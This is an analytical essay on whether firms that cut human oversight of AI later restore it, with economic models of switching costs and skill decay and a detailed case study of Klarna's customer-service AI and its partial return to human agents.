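# Reversals of AI automation as evidence on whether declines in human oversight are sticky

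## What counts as a reversal and what it means for a decline to be sticky

A reversal of AI automation is the return of human workers, or of human review, to a task after AI had replaced them. Typically, a company installs an AI system to answer customers or inspect products, lays off many of the people who did that work, finds some months later that the system performs worse than managers expected, and hires people again. The best known case is the payments company Klarna, which resumed recruiting human customer service staff in 2025. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...*, an Associated Press report, notes that these reversals have been nicknamed the "AI boomerang", although it is hard to know how common they are.

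Human oversight is people's ability in practice to check, correct or stop what an automated system does. Firms that adopt AI often have reasons to reduce this oversight. Some have taken people off a task, discovered that this was a mistake and put people back. These episodes matter to AI safety because they may show that firms can also recover oversight they have given up, depending on what they removed, what they restored and how long the restoration lasted.

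### Why recovery matters

The worry about declining oversight predates most of the cases. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) suggested that people might check AI outputs carefully at first, but that firms might drop the checks "in the name of efficiency" after months or years without needing to make a correction. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) added that a company that keeps strict human oversight would probably fall behind rivals that hand more control to AI, perhaps so far behind that it could no longer compete. Each firm then has a reason to cut its checks even if all of them would prefer that everyone kept them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) derives a similar result for jobs, in which competing firms automate more than they would if they cooperated, although every firm can see that automation reduces workers' income and spending. Because that paper is about lost demand,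 it supports the argument about oversight only by analogy.

The pressure also grows as automation proceeds, because a process can run only as fast as its slowest stage. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Suppose a programmer needs nine hours to write a software change and a colleague needs one hour to review it. Skipping the review saves a tenth of the time. If an AI writes the same change in six minutes, the same one-hour review takes up more than 90 per cent of the total time, and skipping it makes delivery eleven times faster.

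This explains why firms would cut human oversight, but not whether the cuts would last. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the stronger claim that livelihoods may come to depend on automated processes that "no longer permit easy unwinding", while people lose the skills they would need to take back control. If that is right, cutting oversight first and finding out later whether it was a mistake is a poor plan. If it is wrong, competition is much less dangerous, because a firm that cuts too deep loses money through errors until it restores the checks. These works argue from incentives and scenarios. Companies that cut too far and then reversed course offer a way to test those arguments against events.

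### Workers, reviewers and the authority to stop

A company can remove three things from a task: the people who do the work, the people who review it, and the authority to stop or correct the system. Human review, in which a person examines work or a decision before or after it takes effect, is one form of oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that researchers regard human review as key to overseeing any AI system. It also finds that most research on the subject is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, and little of it describes what happens in workplaces.

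*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest basis for distinguishing workers from reviewers. It divides any use of AI into a task layer and an oversight layer. In its example, a hospital uses software to look for bleeding in head scans. The radiologist who reads a scan with the software's help belongs to the task layer. The senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and the safety officer who watches for a decline in the software's performance belong to the oversight layer. Oversight in this sense requires people to monitor the system and intervene when something is wrong. An organisation has to assign this job deliberately, train people for it and give them time. A hospital that hires ten more radiologists to read scans has added to the task layer but may have left the oversight layer unchanged.

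Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw a similar line by asking what would happen without the person. A person is a gate if the process can't produce a decision until they contribute, and a switch if the process runs by itself but they can change or halt it from outside. Only switches count as oversight, and only if the organisation has prepared and equipped them to intervene. By this definition, someone who must click "approve" on every decision, without judging any of them, is not an overseer. This terminology is a little too strict for judging what a firm has lost. If an engineer must sign off on work, and reads it and sometimes sends it back, the sign-off is a real check even though the engineer is a gate. A firm that abolishes it has less oversight than before. The useful part is the test of whether the person examines the work and can change the result.

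That second condition is the reason to treat authority separately. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish reviewing AI agents' work from authorization, which means approving decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14* requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and halt the system. *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority". These duties do not apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the new starting dates, depending on the type of system, so firms that restored review before then did it for other reasons.

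A hypothetical support desk shows how the three can change independently. At an online shop, fifty agents answer customers, five senior colleagues review a sample of the replies, and a duty manager can block any refund. The shop then brings in a chatbot that answers customers and pays refunds by itself. It keeps ten agents, moves the five reviewers to other work, and removes the duty manager's power to block refunds because holds delay them. Complaints then increase.

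Suppose the shop responds by hiring thirty agents to take calls from customers who refuse to deal with the chatbot. A newspaper could fairly report that people have come back, but the chatbot still handles most conversations, and nobody reads what it writes or can stop a wrong refund. Suppose instead that the shop hires no agents, but brings back the five reviewers to read a sample of the chatbot's replies each morning and lets the duty manager suspend refunds again. A count of agents would show no reversal, yet the shop has recovered much of its ability to catch errors. If it brought back the reviewers without restoring the power to suspend refunds, they could report wrong refunds accurately, but only after the money had gone.

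In practice, doing the work and overseeing the AI can overlap. An agent who takes over a failed chat sees what the chatbot got wrong and may report it, so returning workers can bring some oversight with them. Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles, but warn that running a process can leave someone without the distance needed to oversee it. How much oversight returns with the workers depends on what managers ask them to look at and what happens to their reports, which press accounts seldom cover. Bussewitz reports that hiring managers told the staffing firm Robert Half they had refilled jobs cut for AI because the roles required "human oversight" and skills such as relationship management. This reason doesn't establish whether the new employees ever examine an AI system's output.

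Human review can also return in name only. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is present but lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes detecting this by planting known faults in the work and counting how many the reviewer catches, or by comparing the reviewer's override rate with the machine's error rate. If a chatbot gets 2 per cent of its replies wrong and a reviewer passes a thousand of them without objecting, the reviewer has missed about twenty mistakes and the review is a formality.

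### What does not count

Cancelled pilots and dropped plans are not reversals. If a bank tries a chatbot alongside its staff for three months and then abandons it, nobody left the task, so there is nothing to restore. If a company announces that it will replace two hundred people and then decides not to, it has shown that managers can change their minds before a cut, which is much easier than reversing one afterwards.

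A reversal requires that AI took over a particular task and that people later returned to it. Ordinary rehiring can be hard to distinguish from this. A firm may dismiss people in a slump, attribute the cuts to AI because that sounds better to investors, and hire again when orders pick up. Or it may cut jobs in one department because of AI and add them in another.

Some returns to human labour are only partial reversals. Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, reports that the research firm Forrester expects employers to bring jobs back offshore or at lower wages. People would again do the work, but they would often be different people, without the experience of those who left.

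### When a decline is sticky

A decline in human oversight is sticky if it persists, wholly or partly, after the conditions that caused it have gone. If a firm keeps few reviewers because its software now makes few mistakes, the cause of the cut remains, so the low number does not show whether the decline is sticky. The decline is sticky if managers know the software makes mistakes and want more review, but cannot get it because the people who understood the work have left.

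The term "sticky" comes from accounting. Anderson, Banker and Janakiraman (2003), in *Are Selling, General, and Administrative Costs “Sticky”?*, followed 7,629 firms over twenty years and found that these overhead costs rose by 0.55 per cent when sales rose by 1 per cent, but fell by only 0.35 per cent when sales fell by 1 per cent. They attribute this to managers hesitating, in a slump, to dismiss people they may soon have to replace. The concern about AI is about the opposite direction, that human oversight will be hard to increase again once it has fallen. The study also found that the stickiness partly reversed in the following year and was weaker over longer periods, so a cut in oversight that looks permanent after six months may only be slow to reverse.

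Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, uses a mathematical model to show how a decline could outlast its cause. People in the model work either with their own skill or with AI, and they tend to copy peers who do better. Skill grows with practice and erodes with reliance on AI. If an expert's unaided work is worth 1, a population of experts takes up AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. But once everyone relies on AI and has lost their skill, unaided work spreads again only if the value of AI-assisted work drops below 0.32 at the model's standard settings, or 0.49 if people relearn twice as fast. Between the upper and lower thresholds, either state can persist, depending on the population's history. A period of very cheap AI can therefore leave a population dependent on it even after prices return to their earlier level.

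The model concerns people's skill at a task, and its unskilled workers can recover that skill only by practising. A firm can also recover it by hiring someone who never stopped practising, as long as such people exist.

### Four measures

Four measures make cases comparable, and rival accounts of automation predict different values for them. The restored share is the part of a cut that a firm later undoes:

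restored share = (level after return − level after cut) / (level before − level after cut)

The reversed share of a decline is 0 if none of the lost oversight returns and 1 if all of it does. A company might employ 100 reviewers, cut them to 20, raise the number to 60 ten months later, and cut it to 30 a year after that.

| Moment | Reviewers | Restored share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 100 | |
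| After the cut | 20 | 0 |
| Ten months later | 60 | (60 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.5 |
| A year after the return | 30 | (30 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.125 |

Suppose a company cuts its reviewers from 100 to 20, brings the number back up to 60, and a year later reduces it to 30. Half the cut had been reversed when the reviewers returned, but a year later only an eighth of it is still reversed. The "level before" has to stay at 100 throughout, because managers who have come to regard 60 as normal will see the last step as a halving, when the company is 70 per cent below its original number of reviewers. A decline works like a ratchet when each cut becomes the new normal and movement goes mostly one way.

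The choice of unit can change the result as much as the choice of date. Suppose each reviewer checks 100 cases a day, so the original 100 reviewers covered all 10,000 cases, and AI then doubled the caseload to 20,000. Twenty reviewers would cover 10 per cent of the new caseload and sixty would cover 30 per cent. Measured by coverage, the restored share at the return is (30 − 10) / (100 − 10), or about 0.22, less than half the figure for headcount. Announcements in full-time equivalents need similar care because they measure an amount of work, expressed as the number of full-time staff who would do it. If an announcement says that software does the work of 300 full-time equivalents, readers cannot tell from this how many people lost their jobs.

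Delay is the time from the cut to the return, which is ten months in the example. It also helps to record when the firm noticed the failure, if that is known. A firm that noticed a problem at once and then spent nine months looking for staff had trouble restoring what it had cut, while a firm that took nine months to notice and one month to act did not.

Switching cost is the one-off cost of removing people from a task or bringing them back. Anderson and colleagues include severance pay and the cost of recruiting and training new employees, as well as losses that are not billed, such as low morale among those who stay and the break-up of teams that worked well together. In Lambiotte's model, the cost falls on those who stop using AI and grows the longer they have relied on it, so a long delay would make a return more expensive. A firm may not notice this cost growing. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term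 Fragility* (2026) argues that companies that reduce their staff can maintain their output while losing the capacity to recover from failures they have not faced before.

Durability is how long a restored level lasts before the firm cuts it again. In the example, it is one year. If a reversal is still in force, we know only its minimum durability. If reviewers came back eight months ago and are still there, durability is at least eight months. Most reversals of AI automation are so recent that a minimum is the best figure available.

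## What a reversal can and cannot show about stickiness

When a company brings people back to a task, this shows only that its losses grew large enough to justify the trouble of going back. It doesn't show how large the losses had to be, or how many firms with smaller losses never reversed their cuts. So one reversal doesn't establish that excessive cuts generally correct themselves.

Three accounts of how firms adjust imply different patterns of reversal. Under free adjustment, a firm reverses a cut in human oversight as soon as the cut becomes unprofitable. Under costly adjustment, reversing the cut is itself expensive, so the firm tolerates moderate losses, acts late, and restores people only where the losses are worst. Under a ratchet, the firm rarely reverses the cut, and if it does, it soon cuts again.

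| Account | Failure needed | Restored share | Delay | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free adjustment | Any loss larger than the saving | Close to 1 wherever AI has stopped paying | Little more than the time it takes to notice | Until AI does the task better |
| Costly adjustment | A loss well above the saving | Partial | Long | Fairly long, because another cut also costs money |
| Ratchet | A disaster, or pressure from outside | Close to 0 | Very long or endless | Short |

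### The band of inaction

Suppose a firm saves an amount w in each period by removing people from a task, and loses an amount L in each period because the work gets worse. Its managers look T periods ahead. They will remove people if

(w − L) × T > cost of removal

and bring them back if

(L − w) × T > cost of return.

Suppose w is 100, T is 10, removing people costs 50, and bringing them back costs 300. The firm removes people when L is below 95 and brings them back only when L is above 130. Between those two figures it leaves staffing as it is, whether or not it has already made the cut. Economists call this range a band of inaction.

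If managers expect L to be 80, the cut looks worth 150 over ten periods, so they make it. Suppose L then turns out to be 120. The firm is now losing 20 per period, or 200 over its horizon, but reversing the cut would cost 300, so it leaves the cut in place. The managers would not have made the cut if they had known the true figure. The decline is therefore sticky, even though no one has behaved irrationally. If L were 140 instead, reversing the cut would cost 300 but avoid losses of 400, so the firm would bring people back.

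The band's width is the sum of the two switching costs divided by T, which is 35 here. If both costs were zero, the band would shrink to a single point at 100. The level of L at which managers restore people falls as they look further ahead, from 160 with a horizon of five periods to 110 with a horizon of thirty.

The idea comes from work on why firms enter and leave markets. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, derived separate trigger prices for entry and exit and found a significant gap between them even when sunk costs (costs a firm can't recover) were small. Because prices in that model move unpredictably, firms wait longer than the switching costs alone would justify, so the simple sum above probably understates the band. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* shows that the band tends to widen as sunk costs grow. *Optimal automation under overdispersed discrete risk* (2025)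 applies similar reasoning to automation and suggests that firms delay reversal while uncertainty stays high.

Firms do seem to behave like this. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that they stay in business for long periods while operating at a loss. A company that keeps a disappointing chatbot for a year may therefore already know that it is disappointing.

### Reading the cost of return from a reversal

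In this model, a reversal sets an upper limit on the cost of return. If a firm brings people back when L is 140, the return must have cost less than 400. If it doesn't bring them back when L is 120, the return would have cost at least 200. A reversal therefore rules out total irreversibility, which would require an unlimited cost of return, but not considerable stickiness. A reversal after a small loss would be much stronger evidence of easy recovery, because a firm that brought people back when L was 103 would have faced a cost below 30. The strength of the evidence in each case therefore depends on how bad things got before the firm acted. Firms seldom publish anything like L, so outsiders have to infer it from refunds, repairs and complaints.

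The restored share also doesn't show how much of the remaining decline is sticky. Suppose a firm replaces ten equally large teams, expecting an L of 80 for each. L turns out to be 80 for three teams, 115 for four and 150 for three. The firm brings back only the three teams with an L of 150, so the restored share is 0.3. If adjustment were free, it would also have brought back the four teams at 115. Of the 0.7 that was not restored, 0.4 is therefore sticky, and 0.3 is missing because AI does those tasks more cheaply. An outsider who sees only that three teams returned can't separate the two.

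Human review poses a further difficulty, because L is an average and the losses behind it can arrive steadily or in rare large failures. A chatbot that answers customers badly draws complaints every day, but a firm that stops reviewing work that is usually fine may go a long time without a loss. Suppose the lack of review creates a one in ten chance, each period, of a failure costing 1,400. The average loss is 140 per period, enough to justify a return to review. Yet the chance of ten periods without a failure is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent, and in those cases managers see a saving of 100 every period and no losses.

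The same thing can happen after a reversal. If restored reviewers catch the errors, the failures stop, and managers again see a cost of 100 per period and little visible benefit. This could make the reversal short-lived, as the ratchet account predicts. The incentives needed to make people oversee AI effectively may also become prohibitively expensive as AI becomes more reliable, according to a 2025 result by Bastani and Cachon cited in *The AI Layoff Trap*. The return of customer-facing workers is therefore weak evidence about whether review would return.

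L also includes only the losses that the firm itself bears. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models firms that weigh spending on verification against their own liability for failures, including legal penalties and reputational damage. When that liability is close to zero, verification budgets fall to the minimum feasible level. In the example above, if worse work does 200 of harm per period, the firm will restore people only if it bears more than 65 per cent of the harm. A firm that bears half has an L of 100 and does nothing. Its inaction is weak evidence of how hard a return would be, because the firm has no strong reason to attempt one.

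### When the cost of return grows

So far the cost of return has been fixed at 300. Suppose instead that it starts at 300 and rises by 50 in each period after the cut, as former employees settle into other jobs and those who remain forget how the work was done. With L at 140, a return avoids losses of 400. A firm that notices the problem immediately will go back, but one that takes four periods to notice will not, because the return then costs 500. Costly adjustment can thus become a ratchet, with a modest delay in detection making a reversible cut a lasting one.

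*Perishable Investment and Hysteresis in Capital Formation* describes a close analogy. A firm's investment in advertising and dealerships quickly becomes worthless if the firm leaves the market, and it must pay for everything again to return. Firms that know this are slow to leave. By the same logic, a firm that understood how quickly review expertise decays would hesitate to cut it, so the danger is greatest where managers don't realise what they are losing.

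Several recent papers give reasons to expect skills to decay. In *The enrichment paradox* (2026), people learn at a rate proportional to their existing skill multiplied by the share of tasks they still do themselves. If skill falls to zero, learning stops, and even removing the AI completely can't restart it. This is the closest the theory comes to true irreversibility, but it requires skill to reach exactly zero. From any level above that, skill can grow again when people do the work themselves, so for most purposes the model predicts a very slow recovery. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) finds that more capable AI widens the range of starting points from which people end up dependent and unskilled, even though the assistance appears beneficial for longer. The warning would then come late, when going back to unassisted work is already difficult.

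Keeping some reviewers may not prevent the decay. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing AI agents itself wears down the abilities that oversight needs, partly through fatigue and overreliance. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adds that heavy delegation lets errors spread undetected and erodes people's ability to evaluate results. For a firm in that position, returning to human oversight costs more, and the firm underestimates L, so it has less reason to return.

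Hiring experts from elsewhere helps only while other employers are still training them. Catalini and colleagues call the threat to this supply the "Missing Junior Loop". People learn to judge work by first doing the routine parts of it, so when firms automate entry-level jobs, they reduce the number of people who can review AI output years later. Reversing automation would then cost more, even for firms that had cut nothing. This is mostly theory, and it doesn't show how fast the cost grows in practice. A case in which a firm reversed its automation after a long delay and reported what it paid would be better evidence than any of the models.

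### Lasting declines and sticky ones

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) proves a corollary, "Irreversibility of Automation", that seems to rule out reversals. In the paper's model, an organisation gives each task to the human or AI with the lowest risk-adjusted cost, which is the direct cost plus a penalty for risk. For AI, the penalty covers unreliability, breaches of rules and damage to the organisation's reputation. The corollary states that once an AI system's risk-adjusted cost is strictly lower than a particular employee's, the best allocation never gives the task back to that employee.

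The result that an automated task never returns to an employee needs four assumptions: the employee's risk-adjusted cost stays fixed, the AI's never rises, switching costs are negligible, and no outside constraint applies, such as a minimum human share. The result does little more than restate these assumptions. If the employee costs 100 and the AI costs 80 now, the AI will always be cheaper, so an organisation that always chooses the cheapest candidate will never return the task to the employee.

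The paper acknowledges that the irreversibility "is not absolute" and lists changes that would permit a return to human employees: employees improve their skills, the AI becomes riskier, regulators impose new constraints, or switching costs stop being negligible. The last item is odd, because a switching cost might persuade a firm to keep an employee it has not yet replaced, but it gives the firm no reason to go back to a more expensive one. The other changes could plausibly lead to a return. Many real reversals would also involve a mistake, in which managers believed that the AI cost 80 and then learned that it cost 120. For the purposes of the decision, the AI's cost has risen, which the corollary assumes can't happen, so such a case falls outside the theorem and doesn't contradict it.

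Despite its title, the corollary describes a world with no stickiness. If the AI's cost rose from 80 to 101, the organisation would immediately return the whole task to the employee, as free adjustment predicts. People stay away in this model only because AI stays cheaper, whereas a sticky decline would continue after its cause had gone. Economists call this persistence hysteresis, which Dixit (1991) defines in *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis* as "permanent effects of temporary shifts".

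The distinction affects what could be done about a loss of oversight. If a firm wants its reviewers back but finds the return too expensive, keeping a few people in practice or former reviewers on call would help. If the firm doesn't want them back because AI without review is cheaper for it, those measures achieve nothing, and someone would have to change what the firm pays for failures or require it to keep reviewers. Even a requirement has limits, since Banerjee and colleagues show that when AI is strictly cheaper, an organisation facing a minimum human share will keep exactly that minimum. A lasting decline can be as dangerous to the public as a sticky one, because the firm's calculation leaves out harm to others.

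To tell a sticky decline from a merely lasting one, we need cases in which the reason for the cut disappeared. Rapid progress in AI makes such cases hard to observe. Take the firm with an L of 120, which regrets its cut but can't justify the cost of returning. If a better model lowers L to 90 a year later, the firm stops regretting the cut and never brings the people back. The decline was sticky for the first year and merely lasting after that. An observer who looked only at the end would find no reversal and no sign that the firm had ever wanted one.

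### When rivals do not restore

So far each firm has decided without regard to competitors. Now suppose that a firm which restores review while its rivals do not loses sales worth 20 per period, because its work is slower or more expensive than theirs. It will restore review alone only if (L − 100 − 20) × 10 exceeds 300, which means an L above 150. If all the firms restored review together, none would lose sales to the others, and the threshold would still be 130. At an L of 140, each firm would gain 100 if they all restored review but lose 100 if it did so alone, so no firm would be the first to restore it.

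*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) analyses a trap of this kind among local service firms such as law offices and design studios. Each firm either keeps a team of specialists who work with AI or replaces much of the team with AI that it pays for by use. A firm with a team keeps more of each dollar of sales but must pay salaries even when sales are low. Suppose a team earns the firm an extra 10 cents per dollar of sales and costs $100, so it pays for itself only if sales exceed $1,000. Because employees spend their wages locally, each firm's sales might be $1,100 when every firm keeps its team and $900 when every firm has automated. A firm then gains $10 by keeping its team when the others do, and loses $10 by rebuilding its team when the others don't. Both situations are therefore stable, although every firm earns more when they all have teams.

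The paper also includes separate costs for automating and for rebuilding, which involves recruitment, training and the recovery of organisational routines. With these costs, firms with the same starting point may rebuild if they expect the market to grow and automate if they expect it to shrink. This suggests that reversals could come in waves separated by long quiet periods. However, the mechanism is local spending, and the model does not treat human review separately, so it shows only that such a trap is possible.

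*The AI Layoff Trap* is more pessimistic. With ten identical firms, each bears only a tenth of the demand loss caused by its layoffs, so its best choice is to cut too many workers whatever the others do. The excess grows with the number of competitors. No voluntary agreement would hold, so the paper proposes a tax on automation. For Banerjee and Wang, a transfer from firms that automate to firms that keep their teams is enough, and it ends once the teams are back.

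Detecting a trap of this kind requires comparing firms, because a firm held back by its rivals looks the same from outside as one held back by its own hiring costs. If competition is the obstacle, firms with few competitors should restore review after smaller failures than firms in crowded markets. Firms that restore it alone should lose business, or cut again when a rival undercuts them. And in an industry where no firm has restored review for years, firms should restore it together soon after an insurer, a regulator or a large customer demands it from everyone. If that demand later lapses and firms drop the reviewers again, each was probably better off without them regardless of what the others did. If firms keep the reviewers, the obstacle may have been coordination, though the cost of another round of cuts could also explain it.

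## Klarna's return to human customer service

Klarna is a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had weighed too heavily and quality had suffered, and that Klarna would recruit people again. The agents did not work for Klarna, Klarna wanted its new recruits to replace other people rather than the AI, and the AI kept its share of customer chats. These facts contradict most of the story told in many accounts, in which Klarna dismissed 700 employees, regretted it and set about hiring them back.

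### What the assistant replaced

Klarna started shrinking before it had the AI assistant. Its valuation fell from $45.6 billion in 2021 to $6.7 billion in 2022, according to a Bloomberg interview with Siemiatkowski carried in The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). Klarna laid off about 800 people in 2022. Siemiatkowski told CBS News in *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that none of them were customer service agents. He also said Klarna stopped recruiting in October 2023, but according to eMarketer's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*, it froze hiring for all roles except engineers in December. After that, the workforce shrank because Klarna did not replace people who left.

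Klarna then launched the assistant, which it built with OpenAI, in early 2024. At the launch, Fortune (2024) reported Klarna's claims that the assistant handled two thirds of customer service chats, did the work of 700 full-time staff and would bring a $40 million improvement. The trade publication CX Dive also reports that it handled 2.3 million chats in its first month and resolved them in under two minutes on average.

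Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna employed no customer service agents itself. It bought the service from outside companies and needed 3,000 agents on average. The assistant reduced that need by the equivalent of 700 full-time agents, so the 700 figure measures work that Klarna stopped buying. The $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for these suppliers that year and what it now expected to pay them.

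It is unknown how many people lost work as a result. CX Dive reports that Siemiatkowski said on the podcast 20VC in February 2026 that nobody had, because the suppliers moved the agents to other clients. Klarna is not well placed to know, since the agents worked for other companies. The announcement sent shares in the call-centre company Teleperformance down steeply, so investors evidently expected the suppliers to do badly.

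The mistaken version has persisted anyway. The Independent's *Klarna’s AI replaced 700 workers* reported that the company now wanted some of them back. CX Dive wrote that Klarna had "laid off workers" when it adopted the assistant. In August 2026, Chum (2026) still used the Polish headline *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna dismissed 700 workers").

The assistant also replaced less human work than its share of chats suggests. A cut of 700 from 3,000 is 23 per cent, so agents kept more than three quarters of the work. Customers can also phone or write, and the assistant took the simpler questions. The tech writer Gergely Orosz tested it in 2024 and found that it recited Klarna's documentation, then quickly passed him to a person. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, quotes him describing the bot as "basically" a filter in front of customer support.

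Klarna's accounts also suggest that AI was only part of the reason service became cheaper. The newsletter Fintech Takes reviewed the prospectus for Klarna's share listing and found that customer service and operations cost $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. Costs fell more in the year before the assistant arrived ($47 million) than in the year after ($37 million).

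### The announcement of May 2025

Siemiatkowski announced the change of course to Bloomberg on 8 May 2025. Klarna had started a pilot in which customer service agents worked from home and logged in when they chose, an arrangement he compared to Uber. Klarna hoped to recruit students, people in rural areas and enthusiastic customers. Only two agents had started work, but Siemiatkowski wanted such agents eventually to replace "the few thousand human agents" Klarna used through its suppliers.

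The recruits would therefore take over work from human agents at other companies. heise online's *After AI offensive* describes the plan as insourcing instead of outsourcing, and points out that customers had never had to rely on AI alone. The plan would have changed who employed the human agents without returning any of the AI assistant's work to them, so it was not a reversal.

The admission about quality is also ambiguous. Siemiatkowski said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor when organising this", that the result was lower quality, and that Klarna should invest in the quality of its human support. In the Bloomberg article, the remark follows a passage about both outsourcing and AI, so "this" could refer to either or both, though most reporters took it to mean the AI assistant. If he meant only the outsourced agents, he was not admitting anything about AI.

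Klarna denied that it was retreating. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "very much still AI-first" and was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer service agents. In another statement, quoted in Briefly's *As lucrative tech jobs vanish, one company is turning to gig work*, Klarna called the pilot "a small test" that did not signal a reversal. In the Bloomberg interview, Siemiatkowski said he expected the workforce to fall from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year.

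The promise that customers could always reach a person was not new either, since Siemiatkowski had told CBS News in 2024 that Klarna thought it important to keep that option. The pilot may have made human agents easier to reach or better at helping, but Klarna gave no figures for waiting times or for how often the assistant handed chats to them.

Klarna has reported two recruits to the pilot but has published no figure for how many joined later, so nobody outside the company can say how large the pilot became.

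### What happened afterwards

The following month Siemiatkowski told an audience in London that "two things can be true at the same time". *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service* (Davis, 2025) reports that he stood by the decision to stop hiring and use AI, while presenting human service as something for VIPs. He told the newsletter Big Technology more bluntly that the headlines about a reversal were wrong and that the AI effort was accelerating. The assistant was then handling about 1.3 million "errands" a month, which he equated with the work of 800 people.

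On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Klarna (2025) raised the estimate to 853 full-time jobs and put the saving at $60 million, but did not make clear what period the saving covered. Six months after announcing the recruitment drive, Siemiatkowski also told investors that Klarna did not believe hiring was the right approach at that point, apart from small exceptions.

Klarna's estimates of full-time equivalents are hard to check. In its first month the assistant took 2.3 million chats and did the work of 700 agents, or about 3,300 chats per agent. The later figures of 1.3 million errands and 800 agents give about 1,600 errands per agent. If chats and errands were the same, the assistant would have been handling over 40 per cent fewer while replacing more people. More likely, an errand can take several chats, or the assistant was handling longer questions by then. Either way,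 the rise from 700 to 853 depends on how Klarna converts the assistant's work into agents. It may also partly reflect customer growth, which would increase the assistant's work even if its share of enquiries stayed the same.

Klarna's spending on customer service and operations has risen, but this is not clear evidence that human agents returned. CX Dive (2025) noted that, despite the $60 million saving, this spending was $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, up from $42 million a year earlier. However, the total for 2024 was $203 million, or about $51 million a quarter, so the $42 million was unusually low, unless Klarna changed what it counts under this heading. Klarna (2026) reported a clearer increase in its results for the second quarter of 2026, to $58 million from $51 million a year before. That is a rise of 14 per cent, while active consumers rose by 8 per cent and the value of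 purchases by 18 per cent. Klarna may have been paying for more or better human help, but the heading also covers operations, and the extra purchases alone could account for a rise of this size.

Klarna's own workforce kept shrinking throughout. According to Banking Dive, the prospectus listed 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022, 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024. Shibu (2025), in *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*, puts the number at about 2,907 in November 2025. Klarna then reported a decline of 49 per cent since 2022, which implies about 2,800 employees by the end of the year. Some articles from 2026 give a starting figure of 7,000, but the prospectus is the better source. These totals exclude the outsourced agents, so they are evidence about Klarna's demand for staff in general, not about its customer service.

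In February 2026 Siemiatkowski forecast that Klarna would have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030. Munis (2026), in *Klarna’s CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*, reports that he expected no layoffs and was relying on about 20 per cent of employees leaving each year. At that rate, with no replacements, a workforce of 2,900 would shrink to about 1,860 in two years, so Klarna could resume some hiring well before 2030 and still meet the forecast. Fortune (2024) had reported in August 2024 that Klarna was aiming for about 2,000 employees, without a deadline, and the change of course in May 2025 did not alter that aim.

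Klarna has also given its remaining employees a reason to support further cuts. Siemiatkowski promised them a share of the productivity gains in their pay and described them as "rallying" to deploy AI (Fortune, December 2024). By late 2025 average pay had risen by nearly 60 per cent, according to Shibu. Employees who gain from a smaller workforce are less likely to press for rehiring, although they may still object if poor service threatens the business.

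Klarna is growing but still loses money in some quarters. For the third quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) reported revenue of $1,009 million, up 12 per cent, 122 million active consumers and a net loss of $65 million. The financial highlights include no figures for employees or customer service. On 17 November, the day of the results, Klarna opened another AI assistant to a small group of users. It helps with shopping, bookings and returns, and Klarna envisages it handling other everyday service requests, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026).

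### Correction or premium service

One interpretation is that Klarna automated too much, customers complained, and managers corrected the mistake. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, takes roughly this view. She told CX Dive that Klarna had focused on costs without considering the longer-term effect on customers, who complained of generic answers and an assistant that could not handle complicated questions.

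Klarna, however, reported no drop in customer satisfaction after the launch, and later said customers were about as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. Leggett and Klarna could both be right. Suppose that 90 per cent of chats are simple and 10 per cent are hard, and that satisfaction was 80 out of 100 for both before the launch. If instant answers raise it to 82 for the simple chats, and poor answers lower it to 62 for the hard ones, the average is still 80. A manager who watched only the average would not see that service had become much worse in the hard chats.

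But a correction of excessive automation should also have moved work from the assistant back to people, and there is no sign of this. The assistant handled two thirds of chats both at its launch and in May 2025. Any loss of customers was too small to show in the number of active users, which grew by 32 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Klarna has not named any incident that exposed a failure or any measured loss that forced it to act.

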